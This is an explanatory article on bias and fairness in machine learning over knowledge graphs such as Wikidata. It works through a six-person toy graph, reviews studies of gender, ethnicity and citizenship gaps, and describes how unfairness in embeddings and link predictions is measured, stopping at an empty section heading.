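# Bias and fairness in machine learning on knowledge graphs

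## What is a knowledge graph, and how can a model that learns from one be unfair?

A knowledge graph stores facts as typed links between entities such as people, places, occupations and films. Each fact is a *triple* of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, as in (Marie Curie, occupation, physicist). Search engines, digital assistants and recommender systems use these graphs, and machine-learning models train on them to predict missing facts. Many of those facts concern people. Research on bias and fairness studies whether the predictions differ unfairly by gender, nationality, religion, age or some other *sensitive attribute*, what causes the difference, and what reduces it.

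The term "knowledge graph" became common after Google announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) sets out several competing definitions, some of which also require an ontology (formal rules about which kinds of entity and relation exist) and a program that reasons with it. Machine-learning researchers mostly use only the triples. Their usual sources are Wikidata, which volunteers and software bots edit; DBpedia and YAGO, which programs build largely from Wikipedia; and Freebase, an older graph whose extracts remain standard test sets. Das and Soni (2025), in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, started from a Wikidata extract with 1.32 billion triples and 93 million entities. Even a graph that large is missing most true facts about most people.

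### A graph of six people

The following invented family is small enough to work through by hand.

| Person | Gender | Occupation | Family links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | female | nurse | spouse Ben, sibling Cleo |
| Ben | male | engineer | |
| Cleo | female | engineer | spouse Dan |
| Dan | male | engineer | |
| Eva | female | *missing* | parent Ada |
| Finn | male | *missing* | parent Dan |

The table holds fifteen triples, among them (Ada, occupation, nurse) and (Eva, parent, Ada). Eva and Finn are both engineers, but the table doesn't include this because nobody has recorded it. The table has only two genders because most of the studies measure only two. Das and Soni, for instance, left out other genders because Wikidata has so few entries for them.

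An entity's *degree* is the number of links it has. Ada's is five, counting the link from Eva, while Eva and Finn have two each. *Homophily* is the tendency of linked entities to share an attribute. Three of the five family links join people of the same gender, so gender homophily is 0.6. Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, measured 0.80 in a graph of 1.1 million people from Wikidata, with links such as parent and sibling. Part of that figure comes from the graph's gender imbalance. About 82% of the people with both gender and occupation on record are men, so random links among them would join people of the same gender about 70% of the time.

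### What models do with such a graph

In *link prediction*, a model gets an incomplete triple, such as (Eva, occupation, ?), and ranks the entities that might fill the gap. In *node classification*, it gives each entity a label from a short fixed list, using the entity's features and links. *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates both tasks with the dancer Mikhail Baryshnikov. A model can infer the label "person" and the missing triple (Mikhail Baryshnikov, lived in, Russia) from his schooling at the Vaganova Academy.

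Recommendation works in much the same way, with customers and products among the entities. Recommending a film amounts to predicting a link between a viewer and that film. Graphs also supply facts to language models, either as triples that a program looks up and adds to the model's input, or as learned numbers that feed into the model directly. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022) describes the aim as better factual accuracy. *Knowledge Graphs Meet Graph Neural Networks* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists this use alongside question answering, recommendation and predicting drug interactions.

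Fairness researchers have tested node classification mostly on graphs other than knowledge graphs. According to Sasaki, they usually test on a few social networks and on tables of credit or bail records in which researchers have linked similar rows.

### How an embedding model learns

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model learns for each entity and each relation. In TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced in 2013, the head's vector plus the relation's vector should land near the tail's vector, so that Ada + spouse ≈ Ben. The original model measured the distance between the two points. Fisher, Mittal and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings*, used an inner product instead, which is easier to follow by hand:

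score(h, r, t) = (h + r) · t

The dot means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. A higher score means a more plausible triple. If every entity vector has length one, as Bordes and colleagues required, ranking candidate tails by this score gives the same order as ranking them by straight-line distance.

Training needs false triples as well as true ones, and the graph contains no list of false ones. The training program therefore makes its own, by swapping the head or tail of a true triple for a random entity. One step of training goes like this:

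1. Take a true triple, say (Finn, gender, male), and corrupt it to get (Finn, gender, female).
2. Score both.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum. Call the true triple's probability p.
4. Shift the vectors slightly in whatever direction raises p.

With a single corrupted tail, step 4 adds η(1 − p)(true tail − false tail) to the head's vector, where η is the learning rate. It also adds η(1 − p)(h + r) to the true tail's vector and subtracts the same amount from the false tail's. In a realistic run, *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* (Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues, 2019) used 200 numbers per embedding and 1,000 corrupted triples for every true one. Other models, such as ComplEx and DistMult, use a different score formula but train in broadly the same way.

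A known weakness of the procedure is that it can treat true triples as false, because a triple missing from the graph may still be true. For example, replacing Ada with Ben in (Eva, parent, Ada) gives (Eva, parent, Ben), which is treated as false but is probably true.

### How gender gets into a prediction about work

Two numbers per embedding are enough to show what happens to Eva. All six people, both occupations and the relation *gender* start at (0, 0). Male is at (1, 0), female is at (−1, 0) and the relation *occupation* is at (0, 0.5). The learning rate is 1, and the example leaves out the family links.

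The model first trains on the gender triples, comparing each one with the same triple with the gender swapped. All scores are zero, so p is ½. Each man's vector moves by ½ × [(1, 0) − (−1, 0)], which puts Ben, Dan and Finn at (1, 0). Ada, Cleo and Eva end at (−1, 0). The other vectors don't change.

Next come the four occupation triples, each against the other occupation. Ben, Dan and Cleo pull the engineer vector towards their own head-plus-relation vectors, and Ada, as a nurse, pushes it away from hers:

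½ × [(1, 0.5) + (1, 0.5) + (−1, 0.5) − (−1, 0.5)] = (1, 0.5)

The nurse vector ends up at the opposite point, (−1, −0.5). Now the model can score the two missing jobs.

| Query | Engineer | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| (Finn, occupation, ?) | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| (Eva, occupation, ?) | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| (Eva, occupation, ?), trained without Eva's gender triple | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The model predicts Finn's job correctly and Eva's incorrectly, and the two differ only in their gender triples. Without hers, the model would have predicted that Eva was an engineer, because engineers are more common in this graph. Gender affects the job predictions even though nobody designed the model to use it that way. The model had to store gender in each person's vector to score the gender triples well, and it uses the same vector to score occupations.

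After this single pass, the model also ranks nurse first for Cleo, whose real job is in the graph. Further training would tend to correct that, because Cleo's own occupation triple repeatedly adjusts Cleo's vector, but Eva has no such triple. The model is therefore more likely to guess from group patterns when a person has few recorded facts.

Real embeddings encode gender just as clearly. Fisher, Mittal and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict gender from ordinary TransE embeddings of FB15K, a Freebase extract with about 15,000 entities, and it was 99.0% accurate. Always guessing the more common gender would have been 76.7% accurate. Gender information is therefore available to the occupation score, though this result does not show how heavily the score relies on it.

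### How a graph neural network combines neighbours

A graph neural network computes each entity's vector from those of its neighbours. In each round, the network takes a weighted average or sum of the neighbours' current vectors and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Some versions fix the weights in advance, while others, called graph attention networks, learn how much each neighbour should count. On a knowledge graph, the type of link matters too. The R-GCN model of Schlichtkrull and colleagues transforms each neighbour's vector with numbers specific to the relation and its direction, averages the results within each relation, and adds in the entity's own previous vector.

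After one round, Eva's vector contains information from Ada and female. After two, it also contains information from nurse, because nurse is Ada's neighbour. Occupations pick up gender in the same way. The neighbours of engineer are Ben, Cleo and Dan, so a second round brings in male twice and female once. *Mitigating Relational Bias on Knowledge Graphs* (Chuang, Lai and colleagues, 2022) calls this multi-hop relational bias. In its own small example, the two-step path from engineer leads to male with probability 0.625 and to female with probability 0.375.

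These networks suit some tasks better than others. Schlichtkrull and colleagues reported that adding R-GCN to a simpler model improved link prediction by 29.8% on one Freebase test set. A later re-examination, *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021), confirmed that R-GCN classifies nodes well but found that its link predictor needs a lot of computation and is no longer competitive.

### How researchers score the predictions

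To test link prediction, researchers hide some true triples before training, then check where the model ranks the right answers. Suppose we give a trained model three queries about the family. It ranks the right answer first for Finn's occupation, second for Eva's occupation, and fourth for Finn's other parent, who is Cleo.

*Mean reciprocal rank* is the average of one divided by each right answer's rank, here (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 ≈ 0.58. A perfect model scores 1. *Hits@k* is the share of right answers that rank in the top k, so here Hits@1 is 1/3 and Hits@3 is 2/3. Before ranking, researchers usually remove other answers that the graph already lists as true, so that Dan, Finn's recorded parent, does not lower Cleo's rank.

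Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, warn that neither figure is comparable between graphs of different sizes, and that high-degree entities can dominate the average because they occur in so many test triples. Averages are also a problem for fairness because they can hide differences between people. On the occupation queries, Finn's reciprocal rank is 1 and Eva's is 0.5, but the overall average of 0.58 doesn't show this gap.

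### Data bias and algorithm bias

*Data bias* is a skew already present in the facts. One simple measure of it is the share of all men who hold an occupation minus the share of all women who do. *Diversity matters* (Das, Guda and colleagues, 2023) applied this measure to Wikidata. In the family graph, two of three men and one of three women are recorded as engineers, so the score for engineer is 1/3.

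*Algorithm bias* is any change the learning method makes to that skew. Suppose the small TransE model fills the two gaps with its top guesses, engineer for Finn and nurse for Eva. Now all three men and still only one woman are engineers. The score is 2/3, double the 1/3 that the true facts would have left. If someone saves the model's guesses to the graph, the next model will train on them as data.

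Data can be biased without containing errors. Kraft and Usbeck give the example of a graph that accurately records every US president as male. A model that extrapolates from it will in effect predict that only men can hold the office. Whether such a skew should carry over into predictions is a question of values, and different fairness measures, such as equal rates of a given prediction across groups or equal accuracy across groups, reflect different answers.

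### What harm a skewed prediction does

If an assistant tells its users that Eva is a nurse, it misrepresents her and repeats a stereotype. This is a *representational harm*, a category that includes stereotyping, demeaning and erasure (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025, *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*). If a recruiter's software searches the same graph for engineers and leaves Eva out, she may lose a job. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) calls the unfair loss of opportunities or resources an *allocational harm*, and gives employment, finance and housing as typical settings. Visibility can also be a resource when a place near the top of a ranked list brings customers or readers.

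Researchers do not fully agree on how to classify these harms. Das and Soni count it as representational harm when a model predicts women's occupations less accurately than men's, whereas Corvi and colleagues put quality-of-service harms in a separate category. One error can also cause several kinds of harm. Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues imagine using embeddings to check new facts before they enter a knowledge base. A true statement that a woman is a politician would then be less likely to be accepted than the same statement about a man.

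### Where one can intervene

*Debiasing*, meaning any step that aims to reduce measured unfairness, can happen before, during or after training. *Unbiased GNN Learning via Fairness-Aware Subgraph Diffusion* (2025) sorts methods for graph neural networks this way, into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, and the same division works for embeddings.

Before training, one can change the data, for instance by entering Eva's real job or by deleting triples. The 2025 paper argues that many of these methods target one presumed form of bias and so carry over poorly to other settings. Fisher, Mittal and colleagues found that they could often still predict a person's gender after deleting the gender triples, because other relations correlate with it. During training, one can add a penalty to the learning objective, such as one that makes gender hard to recover from a person's vector.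 After training, one can change the model's output without changing the model, by moving engineer up Eva's list or by re-ordering the recruiter's list of candidates.

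## How does bias get into a knowledge graph?

Bias can enter a knowledge graph when someone decides which people merit an entry, when an editor or a program adds facts about them, and when those facts have to fit the graph's categories. In 2022, Kraft and Usbeck looked for evidence of social bias at each step and found only 18 peer-reviewed papers published since 2010. They traced the bias to volunteer contributors, hand-made ontologies and software that extracts facts from text. In *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues gathered 45 papers on gaps in Wikidata alone.

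The family of six illustrates three kinds of skew. If Ada has a cousin whom nobody entered, the graph is missing a person. Eva's unrecorded job is a missing fact about a recorded person. If someone filled in both missing jobs correctly, the graph would show that all three men but only two of the three women are engineers, which is skewed but true. Graphs also contain errors, which matter most when a program wrote the triples.

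### Who gets an entry

Wikidata's rules require that "serious and publicly available references" describe an entity. Zhang and Terveen (2021), in *Quantifying the Gap*, take this rule to apply to everyone with an entry. Who appears in the graph therefore depends on whom publishers and journalists have already covered. *Wikidata and Gender Equity in Publishing* gives the example of Donna Strickland, who had no English Wikipedia article until after she won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

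Older reference works include few women. In *Using Wikidata to Quantify the Gender Gap in Biographical Resources*, Martel and Villeneuve counted biographies in 80 encyclopedias and dictionaries linked to Wikidata. Women were the subjects of 14% of the biographies overall, 11% of those in the Encyclopædia Britannica and 3% of those in the Biographical Directory of the United States Congress. These figures are estimates because many of the works have only some of their entries linked. Without the two largest databases, the overall figure was 11%. In *Cartographier le fossé des genres dans les ressources biographiques*, Martel and Villeneuve (2026) found 11.2% across 101 works.

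Wikidata does better than that, but published figures for its share of women use different denominators. Some divide the number of women by everyone in the graph, while others divide it by only the people with a stated gender. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) has the newest count.

| Date of data | Source | Women among all people | Women among people with a stated gender |
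|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Zhang and Terveen | under 22% | not given |
| June 2024 | Martel and Villeneuve | 20.9% | 25.7% |
| August 2026 | Kronk | 23.0% | 28.7% |

The 25.7% and 23.0% follow from the other published numbers. Most of the apparent jump from 22% to 28.7% comes from the change of denominator. Even the smaller rise since 2024 is uncertain, because Kronk downloaded records for 6.5 million people, while figures in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) imply that Wikidata has about 11 million. The people missing from Kronk's data may have a different gender mix. Non-binary and trans people together make up 0.02% of those with a stated gender in Kronk's data.

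### Who edits

Women are about 13% of Wikipedia's editors, according to a 2023 survey cited by Martel and Villeneuve. In the dissertation *On Knowledge in AI*, Kraft (2025) describes the Wikidata community as male-dominated, West-centric and "overtly sexist", and argues that its power structure produces gaps in the graph.

One plausible source of bias is that people write about what interests them. Zhang and Terveen sorted Wikidata's entries for US citizens born since 1950 into five-year birth groups. American football player was the most common occupation in six of the ten groups, and 99.8% of those players are men. They suspected that male editors' interests were partly responsible, but they had no data on who the editors were. Sports also get a lot of press coverage, which makes players easy to document. The editors' gender cannot be the whole explanation, since Britannica, which is not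 written by volunteers, has a smaller share of women among its biographies than Wikidata.

Language has a similar effect, because editors work mostly in their own. In Kronk's data, 88% of people have an English description, 8.4% a Hindi one and 1.8% a Swahili one. Small groups can also be overrepresented. Czech accounts for over 7% of the languages Wikidata lists people as speaking or writing, although only about 0.15% of the world's population speaks it. Kronk does not explain the figure, but a bulk import or a few busy editors could have caused it.

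Contributors may also disagree about what is true. In 2019 Gianluca Demartini asked paid crowd workers whether Catalonia is part of Spain, and their answers varied widely. Kraft and Usbeck attribute this more to the media people follow and the debates around them than to unconscious prejudice. Demartini proposed asking contributors for evidence and recording their demographic background, so that others could trace where a claim came from. The experiment does not show how much of this disagreement ends up in a graph. Wikidata encourages its editors to cite references, and editors can correct one another.

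### What the schema allows

The opinions of the people who design a graph's ontology can shape its rules. Kraft and Usbeck give the examples of how many spouses a person may have and whether a given person counts as a terrorist or a protester. They also report that James Geller and Navya Kollapally found that gaps in a medical ontology led to under-reporting of race-specific incidents.

Kraft also argues that gaps in Wikidata can work like what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls *hermeneutical injustice*, in which people lack the shared concepts to make sense of their own experience. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, an office worker at Cornell University who quit in the 1970s after repeated sexual harassment and was denied unemployment benefits because no available category fitted her reason for leaving. Similarly, Kraft argues, if Wikidata has no suitable concept for a fact, even a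 willing editor cannot record it.

Having more gender categories helps, but it also changes who is counted in each one. *Assessing knowledge organization systems from a gender perspective* contrasts Wikipedia's few gender categories with Wikidata's wider range. Wikidata stores "trans woman" separately from "female", so a researcher who searches only for "female" leaves out trans women. In *Non-Binary Gender Representation in Wikidata*, Metilli and Paolini warn that implicit biases in such data can lead to discriminatory applications, particularly against trans and non-binary people.

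Templates that list which facts to record can also cover some groups and not others. Ripoll and colleagues found templates for Swedish soccer players and Chilean women's football players, but none for players from other countries. Editors describing those other players must decide for themselves what to include. This could make some countries' players better described than others, though the review cites no measurement of the effect.

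### Which facts get filled in

Once a person has an entry, many basic facts may still be missing. Kronk's data show how much this varies.

| Fact | People who have it | What the recorded values look like |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 80.3% | 28.7% women |
| Citizenship | 38.3% | about 53% Western European or North American, against 14% of the world's population |
| Birthplace | 36.1% | 2.5% rural among those classified, against a global baseline of 27.4% |
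| Ethnic group | 1.2% | African American is the most common value, at 22.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 0.23% | 75.5% not heterosexual |

The rural figure is probably too low because Kronk used modern maps and so counted as urban any village that a city has since absorbed.

Recorded values can be misleading, as the table shows for sexual orientation. Three quarters of the notable people with a recorded orientation are not heterosexual, but this is not a usable estimate for all notable people, because editors tend to record orientation when it differs from what they assume to be the norm. Assuming that everyone without a recorded orientation is heterosexual doesn't give a usable estimate either, since the non-heterosexual share then drops below 0.2%, far under the roughly 12% that Kronk derives from international surveys.

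Statisticians distinguish three patterns of missing data. Values are *missing completely at random* if the gaps are unrelated to anything about the person. They are *missing at random* if other recorded facts account for the gaps, for example if birthplaces are missing mainly for people born before 1900. They are *missing not at random* if the gaps depend on the missing value itself, as when editors note that someone is gay but not that someone is straight. Researchers can use the other recorded facts to correct the totals in the second case, but those facts aren't enough in the third. Kronk's tests ruled out the first pattern for every attribute. They suggested the second for gender, citizenship, birthplace and occupation, and the third for ethnicity and sexual orientation, although no test on the recorded data alone can prove which of the two applies.

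Ethnicity labels are also missing unevenly. When researchers labelled prominent Americans by hand for *A Novel Method for Analysing Racial Bias* (2023), they found the ethnicity label missing more often for White Americans. This affects how to read the main study of race in Wikidata, *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata* (Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter, 2021). Wikidata has no property for race, so the researchers sorted the 50 most common ethnic groups into races by hand and compared the result with the world's population.

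| Group | Wikidata, people with a counted ethnicity | World | Wikidata scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 37.6% | 17.8% | 84.0% |
| Black | 18.6% | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| Asian | 39.4% | 31.1% | 1.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.4% | 24.6% | 5.5% |
| Indigenous American | 0.8% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Shaik and colleagues concluded that Wikidata over-represents White people and under-represents all other races, but in their own totals the Black and Asian shares are also above the world figures. The result for scientists is much more lopsided, and White people's missing labels would, if anything, make it an underestimate. All of these percentages describe only people with a recorded ethnicity, so Ripoll and colleagues are wrong to restate the 37.6% as a share of all people in Wikidata.

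The citizenship results are more reliable, because far more people have a recorded citizenship. Europeans made up 57% of the people counted and 8.8% of the world's population, while Asians made up 18% and 55%. The figure for Africa was zero, but only because no African country was among the 50 most common countries of citizenship. Shaik and colleagues also compared people from all periods of history with today's population, a limitation they acknowledge. Counting only people alive today would be a fairer test.

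### Which names a program recognises

DBpedia and YAGO come mostly from structured parts of Wikipedia, but other graphs come from ordinary text. One program finds the names in the text (*named entity recognition*) and another works out how they relate (*relation extraction*). The graph may leave out a person if the first program misses their name, or a fact if the second misses a relation.

Kraft and Usbeck describe several tests from 2019 to 2021 of bias in programs that recognise names in text. Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues put male and female names from 139 years of US census records into simple template sentences. The recogniser CoreNLP made more mistakes on the female names. The sentences were otherwise identical, so the names must have caused the difference. Shubhanshu Mishra and colleagues ran a similar test on several recognisers, using names associated with different ethnicities.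 On average, the recognisers did worse on non-white names.

Andrew Gaut and colleagues tested relation extraction on Wikipedia sentences about people's spouses, jobs, birth dates and birthplaces. The model recognised the spouse relation more reliably for men than for women, even though more of the spouse examples were about women. Having more examples of a group therefore does not guarantee better results for it. They tried three remedies, and only one, discarding training examples until men and women were equally represented, reduced the bias without making the model less accurate.

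Another experiment suggests why names matter so much. A relation extractor built on the language model BERT did better when given only the two names than when given the rest of the sentence with the names hidden. It was evidently relying on what it had learned about the names, not just on the content of the sentence. All these programs are now several generations old, so their error rates are out of date, but the same tests would work just as well on a current model.

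Even a perfect extractor would reproduce *reporting bias*, the tendency of writers to mention what is unusual and leave out what is ordinary. Kraft and Usbeck suggest that this is probably why researcher was the most common occupation in one study of Wikidata, although only about 2% of people in the US are researchers. Another possible explanation is that Wikidata has tens of millions of entries for scholarly articles, whose authors may have been added too.

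### Common-sense graphs and graphs built by language models

Some graphs, such as ConceptNet, store generalisations instead of facts about particular people. ConceptNet links everyday concepts to their typical properties and uses. In 2021 Mehrabi and colleagues turned its triples into sentences and used classifiers to rate each one as positive, negative or neutral towards its subject. According to Kraft and Usbeck, sentences about CEOs, nurses and physicians were more often favourable, while those about politicians, performing artists and prisoners were more often unfavourable. Several terms related to Islam were rated negative, and the results for "Christian" and "Hindu" were mixed. Mehrabi and colleagues found no significant difference by gender.

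A negative sentence about prisoners may just describe prison, so the results on religion are more worrying. But those results depend on the classifiers, which can be biased themselves. Kraft cites a 2018 test of more than 200 sentiment classifiers in which 75% showed gender or racial bias. Human ratings of the same triples would show how much of the negativity comes from ConceptNet.

Language models can now write a whole graph. To build GPTKB v1.5, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for triples about one starting entity, then about every new entity in the answer, and so on until they had 100 million triples. Ghosh and colleagues audited the result. A second language model with access to web search results judged 75% of a sample of the triples true.

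The gender skew in the graph built from GPT-4.1 is the reverse of Wikidata's, with 1.16 women for every man. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) counted about 15,000 female and 8,000 male values in an earlier version built from GPT-4o mini. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained the model to counter gender bias. But the graph gives a gender for only about 22% of its people, so GPT-4.1 may just mention gender more often for women. The figures for politicians support this explanation, because those with a stated gender include 3.1 women for every man, a ratio unlikely to match the text the model was trained on.

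Stereotypes remain in some occupations. The graph has 39.5 female nurses for every male nurse and 0.38 female software engineers for every male one. It also skews towards English-speaking countries, whose people make up about 44% of the stated nationalities. The audit covers only one model, from 2025, because building the graph cost more than $14,000.

### Does Wikidata mirror the world or add to its bias?

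Kraft and Usbeck concluded that popular graphs exaggerate the biases in society. Zhang and Terveen found that, within the professions they could check, Wikidata was no more biased than the real world. They disagree largely about what to compare the graph with.

Zhang and Terveen chose five professions that matched categories in US labour statistics: chemists, psychologists, sociologists, computer scientists and economists. For each, they compared women's share of the workforce, of professional societies' award winners since 1980, and of Wikidata's entries. Women's share of Wikidata's entries was well below their share of the workforce, but not significantly different from their share of award winners. Female winners were about as likely as male winners to have an entry. Entries on women had slightly fewer facts, 18.4 on average against 19.7, but their automated quality scores were not significantly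 different.

This is decent evidence that editors in these fields did not add much bias of their own, but weaker evidence that the outcome is fair. With only five professions, the test could easily miss a moderate difference, and award committees may themselves overlook women, a question Zhang and Terveen deliberately left open.

The study also found that Wikidata covers men's sports heavily, a bias that comparisons within a profession cannot detect. Suppose a graph has 100 footballers, all men, and 100 actors, half of them women. Women are then 25% of its people. If editors add 200 more male footballers, women's share falls to 12.5%, although the gender mix within each profession is unchanged. Wikidata can therefore match the real gender mix within each profession and still add bias by covering some professions more heavily than others.

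The source of bias may also differ by attribute. Ripoll and colleagues report that a study by David Abián and others traced Wikidata's gender gap to society or to Wikidata's sources. The same study found that the citizenship gap was larger than readers' information needs would explain, which suggests that Wikidata itself contributes to it.

To separate the two causes, a researcher needs a complete list of people who could have been included, drawn up independently of the graph. Then:

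women per man in the graph = (women per man on the list) × (women's inclusion rate ÷ men's inclusion rate)

The ratio of women's to men's biographies is the ratio of women to men in the population multiplied by the ratio of the shares who have a biography. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar studied Wikipedia's coverage of 2,104 female and 3,721 male biology professors at major US research universities. According to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026), 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men had a biography. A female professor was therefore 25% more likely to have one, but there were only 0.57 women for every man, so there were about 71 women's biographies for every 100 men's (0.57 × 1.25 ≈ 0.71). Counting biographies alone would wrongly suggest that Wikipedia was neglecting women.

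*Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reports that women in the census were significantly less likely than men to have a biography until 2018, and that the trend reversed in 2022. It also describes a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, in which women were more likely than men to have a biography, but only in science and technology fields.

Inclusion rates don't show whether the candidates were equally notable. The female biologists with biographies had fewer publications and citations than the men, which Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar interpreted as a sign that men now have to meet a higher standard for inclusion. But citation counts are a fair measure of notability only if women's work gets the citations it deserves.

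Both studies examine only professors, and how Wikipedia rather than Wikidata covers them. Settling the question for Wikidata would require similar lists for many professions, countries and generations, and a check of whether editors' sources cover men and women equally. That check matters because editors who follow the notability rule cannot add people whom no published source describes.

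## How is unfairness measured when a model predicts facts about people?

Comparing a graph with labour statistics or a list of professors shows how far its facts differ from reality. A model can strengthen or weaken any skew in the graph, so its unfairness has to be measured separately. Researchers measure unfairness in the recorded facts, in the embeddings and in the predictions, and a high score at one stage does not guarantee a high score at the next.

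### In the recorded facts

The usual measure of data bias is the one already applied to the family, men's share minus women's:

data bias(o) = Mₒ / M − Fₒ / F

Here Mₒ is the number of men with occupation o, M is the number of all men in the graph, and Fₒ and F are the same counts for women. Styliani Bourli and Evaggelia Pitoura proposed the score in 2020, and Bourli compared it with a plain head count in *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2021). Suppose a graph has 1,000 men and 100 women, and 90 of the men and 80 of the women are singers. A head count rates singing as slightly male, at (90 − 80) / 170 ≈ 0.06, while the score rates it as strongly female, at 90/1,000 − 80/100 = −0.71. Wikidata has several times more men than women, so head counts would make most of its occupations look male.

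Bourli called the comparison of shares "equal opportunity". Most fairness researchers use that name for a measure of predictions, defined below.

One could divide the two shares instead of subtracting them. An occupation held by 20% of men and 10% of women has the same ratio as one held by 0.2% and 0.1%, but the differences are 0.1 and 0.001. Bourli preferred the difference because, in experiments on artificial graphs, popular occupations tended to have the most biased embeddings. The drawback is that a rare occupation, such as nun, can score close to zero even if nearly everyone in it is a woman.

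A cut-off then separates biased occupations from neutral ones. Bourli plotted the number of neutral occupations against possible cut-offs and chose the point where the number rose sharply. For gender in a Wikidata extract, the cut-off was 0.0001, or a hundredth of a percentage point, which gave 275 male, 146 female and 79 neutral occupations. These lists would change if someone read the plot differently.

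### In the embedding

To predict a person's occupation, the model adds the relation's vector to the person's vector and compares the result with the occupation's vector. Fisher and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that checking whether the vector for engineer lies closer to the vectors of men than to those of women does not match this process.

Comparing the scores of one man and one woman is also unreliable. In a comparison of Barack and Michelle Obama in Wikidata embeddings, military commander ranked among the most "female" occupations, although the graph listed 1,077 male commanders and no female ones. Averaging over many such pairs would mostly show that the model gives people high scores for the jobs they have.

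Their solution was to change a person's vector slightly, making it "more male" by the model's own standards, and record how each occupation's score changes. With the inner-product version of TransE, score(h, r, t) = (h + r) · t, the calculation is short:

1. For a person with vector e, subtract the score for "gender, female" from the score for "gender, male". This gives (e + gender) · (male − female).
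2. Find the direction in which changing e raises that difference fastest. It is male − female.
3. Move the person a small step α in that direction, so that e′ = e + α(male − female).
4. Subtract the old occupation score from the new one: (e′ + occupation) · o − (e + occupation) · o = α(male − female) · o.

The person's vector cancels out, so an occupation's score is the same for everyone and depends only on how well the occupation's vector lines up with the direction from female to male. Fisher and colleagues average the score over all the people in the graph, but this formula makes averaging unnecessary. Changing α, which they set at 0.01, rescales all the scores without changing their order.

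In the family example, male is at (1, 0), female at (−1, 0), engineer at (1, 0.5) and nurse at (−1, −0.5). The score for engineer is 0.01 × (2, 0) · (1, 0.5) = 0.02, and for nurse it is −0.02. Eva's engineer score rises from −0.75 to −0.73 and Finn's from 1.25 to 1.27, but Eva's top prediction is still nurse. The measure can show that an occupation leans male without showing that this lean changes anyone's prediction.

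The person's vector also cancels out in DistMult and ComplEx because their scores are linear in it, but the relation vectors affect the result. In the original distance-based TransE, the size of the change differs from person to person. Bourli offered a simpler, faster measure, the projection of the occupation's vector onto the female vector minus the male vector. For the inner-product model, the two measures differ only in sign and scale.

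In *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings*, Du, Zheng and colleagues developed one measure of gender bias for groups and another for individuals, then checked the results against census data. According to Kraft and Usbeck, the scores correlated with the gender mix of occupations in the US, but the graph's own gender ratio did not predict them. Animators in the graph were mostly men, yet animator had a strong female score. A review summarised on the research-news site AIhub found that researchers often propose new measures without properly validating them, and that nearly all the work concerns binary gender and occupation.

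### Can a classifier recover gender from the embedding?

An embedding *leaks* a sensitive attribute if someone can recover the attribute from it. To test for leakage, researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, such as the network that predicted gender from Freebase embeddings. They compare its accuracy on people outside its training data with the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender.

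Deleting the gender triples often does not stop the probe from predicting gender, because other features also predict it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call features that predict a sensitive attribute *redundant encodings*. In a knowledge graph, a given name or membership of a women's football team could be one for gender.

A probe can succeed even when the embedding score shows no bias. Suppose the first number in each person's vector is positive for men and negative for women, and the first number in every occupation's vector is zero. A probe would recover gender perfectly, yet moving a person's vector towards male would not change any occupation's score. Only the embedding score measures whether the gender information affects the occupation scores. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a more powerful classifier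 might have found the pattern.

### Turning a ranked list into a prediction

Most measures of unfair predictions were designed for classifiers, which give each person a label. A link prediction model instead ranks candidate tail entities, such as a person's possible occupations. In *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction*, Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023) treat the top-ranked tail as the label. If Eva is an engineer but the model ranks nurse first and engineer second, the prediction counts as wrong. This method ignores the rest of the list, which ranking measures use, but it works for any model that ranks tails.

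It also creates some difficulties:

- **Several occupations.** If a person is both a poet and a novelist, and only novelist is in the test data, the answer "poet" counts as an error.
- **Rare occupations.** Schwertmann and colleagues kept the eight occupations with more than 100 test triples and pooled the rest as "other".
- **Small groups.** Among the test triples for which they had the person's gender, 1 of the 32 footballers and none of the 26 screenwriters was a woman. The model's success rate for female footballers could therefore only be 0% or 100%, and for female screenwriters there was nothing to calculate.

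Das and Soni turned the task into yes-or-no questions. They hid half of the people's links to each occupation and trained embeddings on the remaining graph. They then trained a second model to predict, from the vectors of the person, the relation and the occupation, whether a given person had a given occupation. For every true triple they added a false one. Precision measured on this balanced sample would be much higher than in real use, because most people do not have any given job.

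Both methods check predictions against the graph. If a model correctly predicts that Eva is an engineer, but nobody has recorded her job, the prediction can count as a false positive. The error rates will be misleading if editors leave out women's jobs more often than men's.

### Four ways to compare groups

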